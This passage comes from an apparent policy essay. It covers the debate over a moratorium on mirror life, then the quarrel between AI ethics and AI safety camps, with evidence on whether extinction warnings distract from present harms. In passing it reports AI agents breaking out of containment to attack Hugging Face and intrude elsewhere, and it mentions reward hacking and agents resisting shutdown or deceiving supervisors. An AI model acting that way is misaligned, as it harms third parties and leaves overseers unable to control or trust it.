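In February 2025, participants at an anniversary conference at Asilomar signed a statement saying that nobody should create mirror life unless research convincingly showed it posed no severe risk. Further meetings took place that year in Paris, Manchester and Washington. Some of the scientists behind the warning had helped found the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, which requested the US National Academies workshop and provided funding for another that Gillum and colleagues ran on 3 October.

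At the October workshop, the organisers polled the 125 participants, many of whom worked in university biosafety programmes or federal oversight. Asked how risky it would be to create mirror life, 36 per cent did not know, and 34 per cent said very or extremely risky. Only 27 per cent wanted to prohibit research explicitly aimed at creating mirror organisms at this stage, while 31 per cent opposed a prohibition and 42 per cent were unsure. Yet 80 per cent thought governments should already be considering regulation. These answers contrast with Glass's remark, repeated in BBC Science Focus, that pretty much everyone agrees creating mirror life is a very bad idea. Agreement seems to be weaker outside the group that studied the risk, although the participants were not specialists in mirror biology, and a person can think something a bad idea without wanting to outlaw it.

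UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium on creating mirror cells, but its recommendations are not binding. Several funders, including the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, have said they will not pay for research leading to a mirror microbe. Britain's main public research funder has only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse. Paul-Enguerrand Fady of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, told Ireland in early 2026 that he was disappointed that major scientific bodies had not imposed a moratorium, even on work leading directly to mirror life.

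*Mirror Life* (UN Scientific Advisory Board, March 2026) judges mirror life to be at least a decade away and calls for international limits well before then. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, November 2026) gives a range of 10 to 30 years. *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* (Nield, November 2026) describes a possible way to detect mirror life. Scientists can do that kind of research without building the organism, and can also test how immune cells respond to single mirror molecules, which Fady thinks should be the next priority.

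### Ting Zhu's objection

Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist at Westlake University in China, leads one of the main laboratories making mirror-image molecules. Zhu (2025) agrees that people should not create anything that endangers health or the environment, but objects to restricting basic research now out of fear of a distant possibility.

Much of his argument is that mirror life is far off. His group took nearly four years to make a mirror protein fragment of about 470 amino acids, the longest so far. It has been working since 2016 on a simplified mirror ribosome, the molecular machine that assembles proteins, and is still years from finishing. That ribosome would make only short proteins. A living cell needs hundreds to thousands of different components, many of which nobody has characterised, and scientists cannot yet assemble even an ordinary self-replicating cell.

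Zhu also fears for research that is already useful. The body's enzymes break down mirror-image drugs slowly, so a dose lasts longer, and the drugs provoke a milder immune response. Dozens are in development, including one that Gillum and colleagues say is in trials for a type of brain cancer. Mirror DNA might store data for long periods, and mirror enzymes might break down plastic without decaying quickly themselves.

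He compares a halt now to banning alternating current before cities had electricity, or molecular cloning before anyone used it to make insulin. The cloning example undercuts his argument, because scientists did pause some cloning experiments in 1974, and bacteria were making human insulin four years later. It would have supported his argument only if the pause had been much longer or broader.

Adamala and colleagues did not ask for a halt to the research Zhu describes, and they recommended no new restrictions on making individual mirror proteins or nucleic acids for research and medicine. They did want to prevent anyone from producing a complete set of mirror genes, or enough mirror proteins to build a cell, and they suggested monitoring sales of some mirror DNA components. Some funders have gone further and told synthetic biologists to avoid enabling mirror life. A cautious grant officer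 could apply that wording to a lot of chemistry, so Zhu's worry that other research will be discouraged is reasonable, even though the original warning was fairly narrow.

### Where research could stop and reassess

Devaraj, Isaacs and colleagues (2025), in *Building Decision Points Into Research's Slipperiest Slopes*, try to clarify the boundary. Two of the five had signed the *Science* warning. The five agree that nobody should create mirror bacteria, but point out that almost all biochemistry produces knowledge that could help someone create them. They therefore propose five possible barriers on the way to a mirror cell. At each one, scientists and the public would stop, weigh the benefits and risks of going further, and decide whether to keep the barrier or choose a later one. This is one way to deal with the control dilemma, because people would make each decision with more knowledge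 than they have today.

The table lists the five barriers from earliest to latest. Some losses at the later barriers are inferred from uses that other scientists have suggested for mirror cells.

| Step that scientists would not take | What stopping there would forfeit | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Making an ordinary ribosome from scratch | Better understanding of how cells make proteins, and more powerful protein drugs | It blocks research with no connection to mirror life |
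| Making a mirror ribosome | Faster production of long-lasting mirror drugs | It blocks the most useful tool in mirror chemistry |
| Enclosing mirror machinery in a membrane or cell wall | Experiments on cell-like mirror systems | Anyone who reached this barrier would be close to a living cell |
| Letting a mirror cell reproduce in the laboratory | Mirror bacteria as drug factories | Scientists would have little reason to build a cell that can't reproduce |
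| Letting a mirror cell survive outside special conditions | Uses in patients or the environment | Evolution, accidents or sabotage could defeat the safeguards |

Devaraj and colleagues do not choose among the barriers, but they suggest that making a mirror ribosome could be the forbidden step for now. Everyone would know when a laboratory had made one, and nobody could build a viable mirror cell without one. WHO reports that some scientists already treat this step as a red line. Adamala told Ornes that getting from a mirror ribosome to a self-replicating organism would be fairly straightforward. Zhu sees a fundamental gap between the two, and thinks the ribosome would greatly speed up drug discovery. Forbidding the ribosome would remove much of the risk and justify the lost medicines if Adamala is right, but it would add very little safety if Zhu is.

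A RAND scientist, replying in *A Firebreak for Mirror Life* in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that the proposal depends too much on people following rules. Devaraj and colleagues cite as a model the line between editing a patient's own cells and editing genes that descendants will inherit, but that line did not stop the Chinese scientist He Jiankui from announcing the birth of gene-edited babies in 2018. He went to prison, and the direct harm was limited to a few people, but a single person who released a mirror bacterium might do unlimited harm. The scientist thinks that such a person could not do the expensive early research alone, so the best protection is for legitimate laboratories to stop well short of the goal. This would sacrifice more benefits than in other fields, a loss the scientist accepts.

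Zhu proposed a different checkpoint, the assembly of an ordinary self-replicating cell from biological components. He argued that governments would still have time to regulate after that, because a mirror version would be much harder to make. Ten months later, in July 2026, Adamala's team announced a synthetic cell called SpudCell. Zimmer and Hernandez (2026) reported in the *New York Times* that it feeds, grows and divides, using 36 borrowed genes and about a hundred kinds of proteins and other molecules. It has ordinary chirality, and it fails after five to ten generations because it cannot make its own ribosomes.

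Whether SpudCell has reached Zhu's checkpoint depends on what counts as self-replicating. The University of Minnesota's *World's first synthetic cell with a complete life cycle* (2026) suggests that it has, but a strict reader would wait for a cell that makes its own ribosomes. A checkpoint needs a definition that scientists agree on before anyone reaches it, and a committee with the authority to halt the research. The mirror ribosome is a clearer test, but it could miss another possible route to a mirror bacterium, described by Adamala and colleagues, in which engineers would alter a living cell to make mirror molecules and convert it step by step.

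### Narrow and broad halts

The 1974 pause was easy to obey because it covered only two kinds of experiment. It was also easy to end, since the signatories had asked for a meeting to reconsider it. Meanwhile, researchers could use safer experiments to find out whether the danger was real. Opponents of SCoPEx objected to the whole direction of the research, so a smaller experiment could not satisfy them, and cancelling a test flight that would have released no particles could not show whether their fears were justified.

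The proposed halt on creating mirror organisms is narrow, but it may last indefinitely. It would end if compelling evidence showed that mirror life was safe. Tests on single molecules could strengthen or weaken parts of the case for the halt, but they could hardly prove that no mirror bacterium would ever spread. A permanent halt is still acceptable if mirror bacteria offer little that chemists cannot provide by other means. An indefinite halt on mirror ribosomes would be much harder to defend because their medical benefit could be large, so a halt on them should have a review date.

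Clear limits also protect nearby research. A UK government note on a January 2025 roundtable recommends firmly distinguishing mirror components from anything that can replicate, partly to avoid stifling useful work. Gérard Escher, an adviser at a Geneva foundation, argued similarly for narrow red lines at a panel described in GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026).

### Warnings from inside a field

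Scientists who call for limits on their own research have something to lose. Berg delayed an experiment, and Adamala gave up a grant-funded project. Adamala and Glass wrote in The Scientist that they rarely call for bans and believe in giving researchers as much freedom as possible. Their warning is therefore harder to dismiss as prejudice against the technology. Colleagues are also more likely to comply with a request from people who understand the work, as they did in 1974.

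But the insiders' expertise did not help them see the danger quickly. Adamala told Ornes that she was embarrassed not to have raised the risks first. Chemists and cell biologists each knew part of the problem, and the person who started putting the parts together was Esvelt, who was not building mirror cells. Participants in the 2019 workshop might have noticed the danger if they had included an immunologist. Insiders also do not always agree. Zhu disagrees with the scientists who signed the warning, and he knows as much about making mirror molecules as any of them.

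Specialists are also poorly placed to decide how much risk everyone else should accept. Asilomar's participants discussed technical matters at length but said little about who would bear the consequences. The Saami Council raised that question about SCoPEx and complained that nobody had consulted the people living in the region, an objection that did not depend on any claim about atmospheric chemistry.

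## What the two sides of the AI dispute hold

The biologists who warned about mirror life gave up work they had planned, but many of the people who warn that AI could wipe out humanity still run or work for the companies that build it, and their critics find this suspicious. Journalists often call the critics "AI ethics" researchers and those who share the fear of extinction "AI safety" researchers. AI ethics grew partly out of research on biased software and the social study of science. AI safety goes back to mid-twentieth-century questions about how to control machines, but many of its researchers now belong to a community formed around preventing existential risk.

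### Why both labels mislead

*Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) describes the two stereotypes in order to criticise them. The stereotypical AI ethics researcher worries about discrimination and mistreated workers, sees these as social problems, and thinks developers could do much more about them. The stereotypical AI safety researcher worries about machines that nobody can control, sees this as a technical problem, and thinks competition between companies and countries leaves developers little choice. Real researchers do not divide so neatly, and people on the same side disagree, for example, about whether AI will soon be able to do most paid work.

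"Ethics" and "safety" are poor names for the two sides. Concern for future generations is also an ethical position, and a man whom police arrest after a faulty face match has a safety problem too. Bristow and colleagues also object to "alignment", the AI safety term for making a system pursue the goals people intend. "Misalignment" is a very mild word for a biased program causing someone to lose a job.

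The two sides also agree on a good deal. Both want regulation and think technology companies usually fail to take their responsibilities seriously. Both fear that flaws in today's AI will be harder to remove later, which is Collingridge's point about entrenchment.

### The statements of 2016 and 2023

Crawford and Calo (2016) complained in *Nature* of a "blind spot" in thinking about AI. They argued that hospitals, courts and employers were already using AI, but nobody had agreed on how to assess its lasting effects on people. Public debate, they said, was mostly about hypothetical cases, such as a superintelligent machine that rules the world or a driverless car that has to choose whom to kill.

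One of Crawford and Calo's examples was a program that predicted which pneumonia patients would develop complications. It usually worked well, but it directed doctors to send patients with asthma home, although asthma puts them at high risk. The hospital had always sent these patients straight to intensive care, so they rarely appeared in the records of people who had needed further care, and the program learned to treat them as low-risk. Someone who knew the hospital's rules could have spotted the mistake. Crawford and Calo therefore wanted lawyers, sociologists and anthropologists to study AI systems at every stage from design to regulation. They still considered thought experiments valuable, so their article was milder than much of what followed.

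In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its preamble explained that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The full text was little longer than the sentence quoted here and did not explain how AI would cause extinction or what governments should do, so people who disagreed about both could sign.

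*Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks* (Sætra and Danaher, 2023) collects some of the replies to the statement. Ryan Calo, who wrote the 2016 article with Kate Crawford, said that if AI threatened humanity, it would do so by worsening inequality, damaging the quality of information and using up natural resources. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson called the statement "openly regulatory interference" and suspected that its real purpose was to disrupt the European Union's planned AI Act.

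Besides complaining about arms races and weak regulation, the June *Nature* editorial objected that a narrow group of executives and technologists was dominating the discussion. In their August article, Hanna and Bender dismissed much of the research behind the companies' warnings as pseudoscience and asked policymakers to rely on studies of people harmed by automated decisions. Their later book, *The AI Con*, discusses both the "boosters" who expect AI to improve everything and those who expect it to kill everyone, as the journalist Morgan Sung explains on the podcast *Close All Tabs*. Hanna and Bender think both groups greatly overestimate the technology.

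People who work on both kinds of harm usually answer that nobody has to choose between them. The press release for the extinction statement called it crucial to address the damage AI was already doing. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, said governments should confront the risk of extinction while also dealing with misinformation and malicious use. In *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk*, in the magazine *Noema*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues replied that legislatures pass only so many laws a year and researchers can study only so many problems. They did not want research on extinction to stop, but they objected to the words "global priority" because a society can have only a few such priorities.

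### The revival in autumn 2026

The dispute intensified again in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and said that it and OpenAI, his previous employer, were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, a researcher still at Anthropic, put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within a decade above 10 per cent. Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that this estimate was "not unreasonable". Within days, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk had joined calls for slower AI development.

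Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, found the timing of the executives' warnings suspicious, since opposition to data centres was growing in the United States and some schools were banning AI from classrooms. Lennard thought guessing whether the executives believed their warnings was a waste of time, because talk of extinction helped them avoid discussing known harms whether they believed it or not. Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026) added that exaggerating AI's abilities had encouraged people to use it in war and health care before it was ready. If that is right, the exaggeration causes harm directly as well as distracting from existing harms.

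According to Goodman's *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs* (2026), several technology executives joined President Trump at the White House on 29 September to sign voluntary safety standards. In an interview about the warnings two days later, Timnit Gebru, who now runs an independent AI research institute, said that companies sell "faulty, unreliable systems" as superintelligent and lobby to police themselves so that nobody holds them liable under existing law (Democracy Now!, *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight*, 2026). She called this regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it.

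Gebru is right that the systems are unreliable, but an unreliable system can also be powerful. The main difference from 2023 is the July attack on Hugging Face, because critics could say back then that nobody had seen an AI system do anything like it.

Some critics of the September warnings also accept part of them. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the industry, rejects the idea that humanity might be gone by 2030 and thinks constant talk of it has made things worse. But he also says AI poses many real risks, and he defends Coxon against people who were spreading lies about Coxon's career.

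### How likely catastrophe is

Bristow and colleagues trace much of the quarrel to a disagreement about whether people could lose control of AI. AI safety researchers generally think that if the technology keeps improving, somebody will eventually be able to build agents that nobody can control. AI ethics researchers generally think the chance of this in the foreseeable future is negligible or even zero. People who dismiss the danger therefore look reckless to those who believe it is real, while those who think the risk is almost zero start to wonder why intelligent people keep bringing it up, and money is an obvious explanation.

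Richards and colleagues say more than most sceptics about what would change their minds. They argue that species have driven others to extinction by competing with them for resources, hunting them, or changing the environment. AI can't yet do any of these by itself. It depends on people to mine metals, make chips, build power stations and repair cables, so a superintelligent machine would have good reason to keep people alive. Somebody would have to automate all that work before the machine could do without people. Each major step would be a "checkpoint" at which people could reconsider the risk and intervene. Another checkpoint would be a government's decision to build autonomous weapons of mass destruction.

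These checkpoints make the disagreement easier to test, because anyone can see whether a chip factory still needs workers. But the argument assumes that the machine would understand its dependence on people and would want to survive. A system that misjudged its dependence or did not care about surviving might kill people anyway. A checkpoint also helps only if people notice it in time, and OpenAI was slow to discover some of its own incidents. Richards and colleagues also count the expansion of data centres as a checkpoint, but companies have been building data centres quickly for commercial reasons, and residents who object are usually worried about water, noise and electricity bills.

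Critics also dispute who is qualified to estimate the risk. Science writer Philip Ball (2026) argues in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* that working in the AI industry makes people less reliable commentators on it, and that most of their predictions have been wrong. In October, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, he calls Coxon a junior researcher and complains that journalists hardly questioned Coxon's authority or Hubinger's. Marcus gives a more useful answer, which is that Coxon's roughly three years at the two companies let him say what people there think but don't make him an expert on everything he talks about.

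Comparing the accuracy of past predictions by people inside and outside the industry could settle part of this dispute, as long as the comparison included forecasts that came true early, as Bostrom's forecast of human-level AI seems to be doing. Ball thinks the real counterargument concerns how the industry frames the debate, not the probabilities. But if the chance of extinction were 10 per cent, it would matter very little who had framed the debate.

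Experiments can also show whether AI agents resist shutdown or deceive the people supervising them, but they cannot supply a failure rate for an event that has never happened. Surveys of AI scientists cannot supply one either, because they collect personal judgements, as Müller and Spielkamp point out in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from the campaign group AlgorithmWatch. Evidence will probably narrow this disagreement for years before settling it.

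### Whose interests the warnings serve

Companies usually play down the dangers of their products, but AI executives have publicized theirs, so critics look for a hidden advantage. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) repeats the older charge that such warnings are advertising, in this case aimed at investors. In *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)* (Duran, 2026), Gebru describes the hidden message as a promise of utopia if the "good guys" control AI and a threat of apocalypse if anyone else does. She connects it to defence contracts and to OpenAI's and Anthropic's plans to go public.

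These theories are hard to test as the critics state them. The Jacobin article says that warnings of extinction have not hurt business, while Lennard mentions that AI shares had fallen during the latest round of warnings. A few days of falling prices neither refute nor support the idea that the warnings are a long-term sales strategy. Gebru told Duran first that companies had been stepping up the rhetoric because of the coming share sales, and then that they were using it as an excuse not to hold them. Her explanation fits whether or not the sales go ahead, so neither outcome would be much evidence of the companies' motives.

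The charge also fits some people better than others. Altman and Amodei have a lot of money at stake, whereas Hinton left Google and Coxon left Anthropic before giving their warnings. Commercial interests can also favour scepticism. Meta's leaders did not sign the 2023 statement, and Meta was then giving away AI models for anyone to download, which rules against runaway AI might have restricted. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, co-wrote the sceptical article in *Noema*, while the head of Google DeepMind signed the statement that the article criticises.

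Better evidence would come from comparing companies' public statements with their private requests to legislators, and from seeing whether they support binding rules that would cost them money. Courts and journalists sometimes obtain such records, so evidence could largely settle this disagreement. But proof that every executive was cynical would not show that AI was safe, though it would be a reason to disregard the executives and ask people with no financial stake in AI.

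### Who is answerable when a system fails

AI ethics researchers object to saying that an AI agent "went rogue" because the phrase makes the agent sound like the culprit and takes attention away from the company. Müller and Spielkamp similarly argue that if people talk about superintelligence as inevitable, governments ask how to prepare for it and forget to ask whether anyone should build it, and under what conditions.

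The July break-in supports both accounts. Nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face, but OpenAI had failed to contain them. Slabe (2026) mentions in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* that Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and found three intrusions it had not noticed. Anthropic said it had left the test environments unsealed "due to a misunderstanding". Such a misunderstanding is an ordinary management failure, even if what the AI did next was new.

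Investigators can find out who knew about a weakness and which precautions they skipped, but courts and legislators must decide how much care the law should have required. Both sides can agree that companies are answerable without giving up their main beliefs. A person can think that AI might escape human control and still hold the company that built it responsible, just as the owner of a dangerous dog is responsible for what it does off the lead.

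### Whose suffering counts first

Gebru recalls asking Musk in 2015 why he worried so much about AI when climate change was the real existential risk. Musk replied that climate change would not kill every human, but AI could. Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, objects to putting threats to everyone in a separate category from threats to many people in an interview excerpted in *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism*. She says AI already endangers low-wage workers, Black people, women and disabled people. She argues that waiting for a danger that includes "the most privileged person in the entire world" implies that harm to everyone else does not matter until then.

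In *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, Baum (2018) sees the same moral principle on both sides. People oppose racial bias because they think every life has equal value. If future lives have equal value too, and there could be far more of them, then preventing extinction can seem more important than anything that happens this decade. Baum admits that this conclusion can seem harsh. Müller and Spielkamp agree that future people matter, but deny that one can add up their lives and use the total to outweigh the rights of someone living now. In their view, the arithmetic only looks neutral, because dignity and justice are difficult to express in numbers.

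No experiment could show whether a life in the year 3000 counts as much as one today, or whether the worst-off people should come first. But the moral disagreement depends partly on the factual one. If Hubinger is right that the chance of extinction within ten years is above 10 per cent, the expected loss is more than 800 million people, almost all of them alive now and many of them poor. That loss would matter even to someone who gave future generations no weight, and Whittaker's own principle would support acting to prevent it. Her objection is much stronger if the risk is tiny or a century away.

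### Proposals to reconcile the two sides

Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh argued in 2019 that splitting AI's impacts into near-term and long-term ones was a mistake, because the two have common causes and how people handle near-term impacts affects the long-term ones. For example, competitive pressure may lead a company to skip tests and release a biased program this year, and a much more dangerous one later.

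Baum proposed that people who care about AI's effects on society should stop arguing about dates and work together against indifference to those effects. In his view, the important division is between researchers who want AI to benefit society and those who pursue it only for its intellectual interest. He suggested three things both sides of the dispute could support: persuading more AI researchers to care about social effects, technical research that makes any AI system safer, and policies that bring AI expertise into government.

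Baum's best example is the technical research. In a 2016 paper, Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, and several colleagues described ways AI systems might cause accidents. One was reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score without doing the task properly. A cleaning robot that earns points for seeing no mess might cover its camera. People on both sides praised the paper, and reward hacking was part of what went wrong at OpenAI ten years later. Baum's advice on policy is weaker. He mentions a law that would require developers to choose the design that benefits society more. Such wording would not go out of date, but a court would have trouble enforcing it.

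Baum also expects some people who start with present harms to come to care about long-term ones. An AI ethics researcher might reasonably interpret this as a plan to recruit people to the long-term side of the dispute.

Sætra and Danaher want both sides to use ordinary risk management. They place each danger on a grid by likelihood and impact. Their tentative version puts human extinction at low likelihood and very high impact, and discrimination at extremely high likelihood and lower impact. A company can then tolerate a risk, reduce it, transfer it, or stop the activity that causes it. Sætra and Danaher compare AI to a chemical manufacturer that has to prevent spills this year and also prepare for the day when its whole business model becomes untenable.

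The grid would at least make people state whether they disagree about likelihood or about impact, but it provides no way to rank a rare disaster against a common injustice, which is most of what the two sides are arguing about. A chemical company also has one board that can decide, whereas nobody has that authority over AI. Sætra and Danaher acknowledge that some critics would refuse to take part. Such critics would see even filling in the grid together as conceding too much. Gebru links the ideas of people who warn of extinction to eugenics, and Emily Bender has said that such people are "not natural allies" of those working on present harms.

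AlgorithmWatch takes long-term risks seriously but wants to approach them through rights and accountability. Müller and Spielkamp, like Kasirzadeh, think that present harms can lead to a catastrophe, for example by weakening democracy. They also claim that the two perspectives will remain at odds as long as one side multiplies small probabilities by enormous numbers of future lives. That is a fair objection to some philosophers, but not to Jones, whose calculation does not depend on future generations.

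In their November essay, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect AI to be transformative and to keep improving quickly, but they think its effects will depend mostly on how fast people and organisations change. They reject both the expectation that superintelligence will remake society and the defence of the status quo. They call for institutional reform and say that society's resilience is the most neglected defence against AI risks. For example, a hospital that can keep treating patients when its computers fail is better protected against both criminals and rogue agents. Resilience helps less if AI improves too quickly for institutions to adapt. Kapoor and his co-authors take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but they do not assume that superintelligence will follow.

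### A shared measure and a conflict over money

Making companies legally liable for damage their AI systems cause would serve both aims. Gebru wants courts to apply existing law to AI companies, and Slabe wants a new corporate offence for preventable harm by AI agents. Together, these rules could cover both a hiring program that rejects older applicants and an agent that breaks into another firm's computers. Either company would then have a reason to test its product more carefully. Insurers might add pressure by refusing cover, as some did for asbestos workers.

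Liability does less to prevent the worst outcomes, because nobody can collect damages after human extinction, and a company facing bankruptcy has little more to lose. To reduce that risk, the law would have to punish companies for near misses and skipped precautions. A criminal offence could do that, and the July break-in would be an obvious test of what it should cover.

Other measures address one side's concerns but worsen the other's. Richards and colleagues point out that limits on the public release of AI models make sense for someone who fears a system beyond human control. But the same limits can make models harder for outsiders to examine and can protect large companies from competition.

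The two sides also compete for research money. According to Müller and Spielkamp, Open Philanthropy directed $336 million to AI safety research, and the British government's AI Security Institute has since set up an international fund for work on alignment. A grant for research on controlling future systems usually can't also pay for a study of how a welfare office's software treats claimants. How much present-harm research loses depends on what the funder would otherwise have done. Baum observes that people who worry about humanity's long-term future tend to weigh AI against nuclear war and global warming, so a foundation with those interests might never have paid for the welfare study. A government with a fixed budget for AI research is much more likely to be choosing between research on present harms and research on future systems.

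## Whether talk of AI catastrophe draws concern away from present harms

When a research budget is fixed, attention to catastrophe could take money from work on present harms. Critics also worry that the public will stop caring about biased software, that newspapers will fill up with stories about killer machines, and that legislators will spend their time on the wrong bills. Any of these could happen without the others, and the evidence is much better for some than for others.

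### Four supposed effects

Critics rarely explain how the distraction is supposed to happen, so Swoboda and colleagues set the argument out step by step. Its first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects:

1. It increases hype about AI and investment in it.
2. Technology executives dominate public discussion of AI policy while arguing for self-regulation.
3. AI companies frame public discussion around future risks.
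4. Political leaders focus their legislative proposals on possible future AI.

The second premise is that if the talk has these effects, it distracts people from the real harms AI causes today. The conclusion is that it does distract them.

For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues asked whether it is happening, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would distract anyone. They concluded that the distraction argument is largely unsupported. One of the seven researchers, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on these risks, so their answers deserve a careful check.

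Critics of catastrophe talk are most convincing when they argue that it attracts investment in AI. Funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion in 2023, but ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than extinction talk, because it excited investors and alarmed other people at about the same time. Even if the warnings did attract money, some of it could have gone towards fixing present problems.

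On the second effect, they reply that academics, politicians and campaigners signed the 2023 extinction statement alongside the executives, and that executives have long dominated policy debates in other industries, such as tobacco and energy, usually by playing down dangers. Against the third, they cite two incidents from 2024. Google's chief executive called biased pictures from its Gemini image generator "unacceptable" and took the feature offline, and whistleblowers accused OpenAI of using restrictive agreements to stop staff from alerting regulators to risks. This is weak evidence, since a company can apologise for biased pictures and still warn of extinction soon afterwards. Both effects have also become easier to believe since the heads of leading AI companies called for a slowdown in September 2026 and several executives signed voluntary standards at the White House.

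Against the fourth effect, Swoboda and colleagues point out that politicians who were hearing about extinction still acted on deepfakes, fraud and bias.

As Swoboda and colleagues word the second premise, it requires all four effects together, so disproving one would defeat the argument. A critic could repair the argument by claiming that any one of the effects is enough. The critic would still have to show that attention to one harm takes attention from another, and they deny that it always does. Swoboda and colleagues concede that some distraction is possible. For example, a developer who worries mainly about runaway AI might see little point in removing bias from training data.

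### What catastrophe headlines do to readers

Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the claim on 10,800 members of the public. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) reports their three online experiments, which took place between February and June 2024. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favorable results afterwards. The first study had 3,000 American participants, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans.

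Hoes and Gilardi randomly divided the participants into four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. Another read about immediate harms, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. To keep the writing consistent, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*.

Participants in the first study then rated how likely AI was to cause, or be capable of causing, various problems. Hoes and Gilardi later realised that this "capability" question might mix up how probable a harm is with how bad it would be. In the second study they asked separately about likelihood (whether the harm would occur within ten years) and impact (how significant it would be if it did). The third study included all three measures.

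As one would expect, the catastrophe headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third. The table shows how the same headlines affected ratings of immediate harms, such as bias, misinformation and job losses.

| Measure | Study | Scale | Change in rating | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
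| Capability | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A P value is the probability of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect. The adjusted version is stricter because the researchers made many comparisons. By convention, a result counts as statistically significant if P is below 0.05.

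Six of the seven changes are increases, though only the first is significant. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a response to the experiments, argues that concern about one danger from AI tends to go with concern about others. The result fits that view. The third study gives it much weaker support.

The exception is a 0.42-point fall in the rated impact of immediate harms, which narrowly missed statistical significance. This fall is awkward for Hoes and Gilardi because impact is the measure closest to the critics' complaint. Someone can think biased software is very common and still decide, after reading about extinction, that it hardly matters. The drop could also be a contrast effect, in which readers rate almost any harm as smaller when they compare it with human extinction but care about it no less.

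The drop did not recur in the larger third study. Its published figures imply a 95 per cent confidence interval of about −0.2 to +0.4, which excludes a fall as large as the earlier one. Participants in the third study rated every harm on the list, whereas those in the second rated one immediate harm chosen at random, so the later measure was probably less noisy. But the third study had no British participants, who had made up half of the second, so British readers may have reacted differently.

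In every group of the third study, people thought AI was more able and more likely to cause immediate harms than catastrophic ones. They rated the impact of the two kinds of harm about equally. That is odd if they were judging impact by the number of victims, and suggests that many understood the term more loosely.

The experiments measured the effect of five headlines, read once, on answers given soon afterwards. Years of such headlines might have a different effect. Participants could also rate both kinds of harm as highly as they liked, whereas newspapers have limited space and legislatures have limited time. A newspaper could drop a story about welfare software to make room for one about extinction, even if its readers still cared about both. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI as human, therefore takes the result as evidence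 against distraction in individuals, but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and the attention of regulators. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

A longer event can change opinions much more than a few headlines. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports surveys of 89 people who attended a Harvard talk and discussion about a book predicting that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. Their median estimate of the chance of existential catastrophe from unimpeded AI development rose from 50 to 70 per cent. Among those who knew little about the subject beforehand, 60 per cent raised their estimates and nobody lowered them. The audience had chosen to come and was already worried. The surveys covered only views about catastrophe, so they cannot show whether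 anyone left caring less about biased software.

### Whether warnings of extinction move people to act

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that people have believed warnings of extinction without acting on them. It gives three psychological reasons: people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to engage with a danger unlike anything in their own lives.

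In an October 2025 survey, 1,063 Americans judged 18 messages, three on each of six themes (jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk). Each person answered 15 questions, choosing the most and least compelling of four messages each time. Messages about jobs ranked first, those about children also did well, and those about existential risk ranked last overall. Existential risk did best among people aged 18 to 24, but it ranked only fourth even in that group.

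This method ranks messages against each other, so one theme had to come last even if all six worked well. It also measures what people find compelling, which may differ from what they do. In focus groups, people worried a great deal about jobs but rarely connected this with politics, because many thought it was up to them to retrain.

*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay that builds on this research, compares what people did in two campaigns. About 300 people came to a London protest in February 2026, the largest yet held by PauseAI, a group that campaigns on extinction risk. Around the same time, more than 1,800 people signed a petition against a data centre in a small Pennsylvania town, and the project was abandoned. The comparison is uneven because signing a petition takes much less time than attending a protest.

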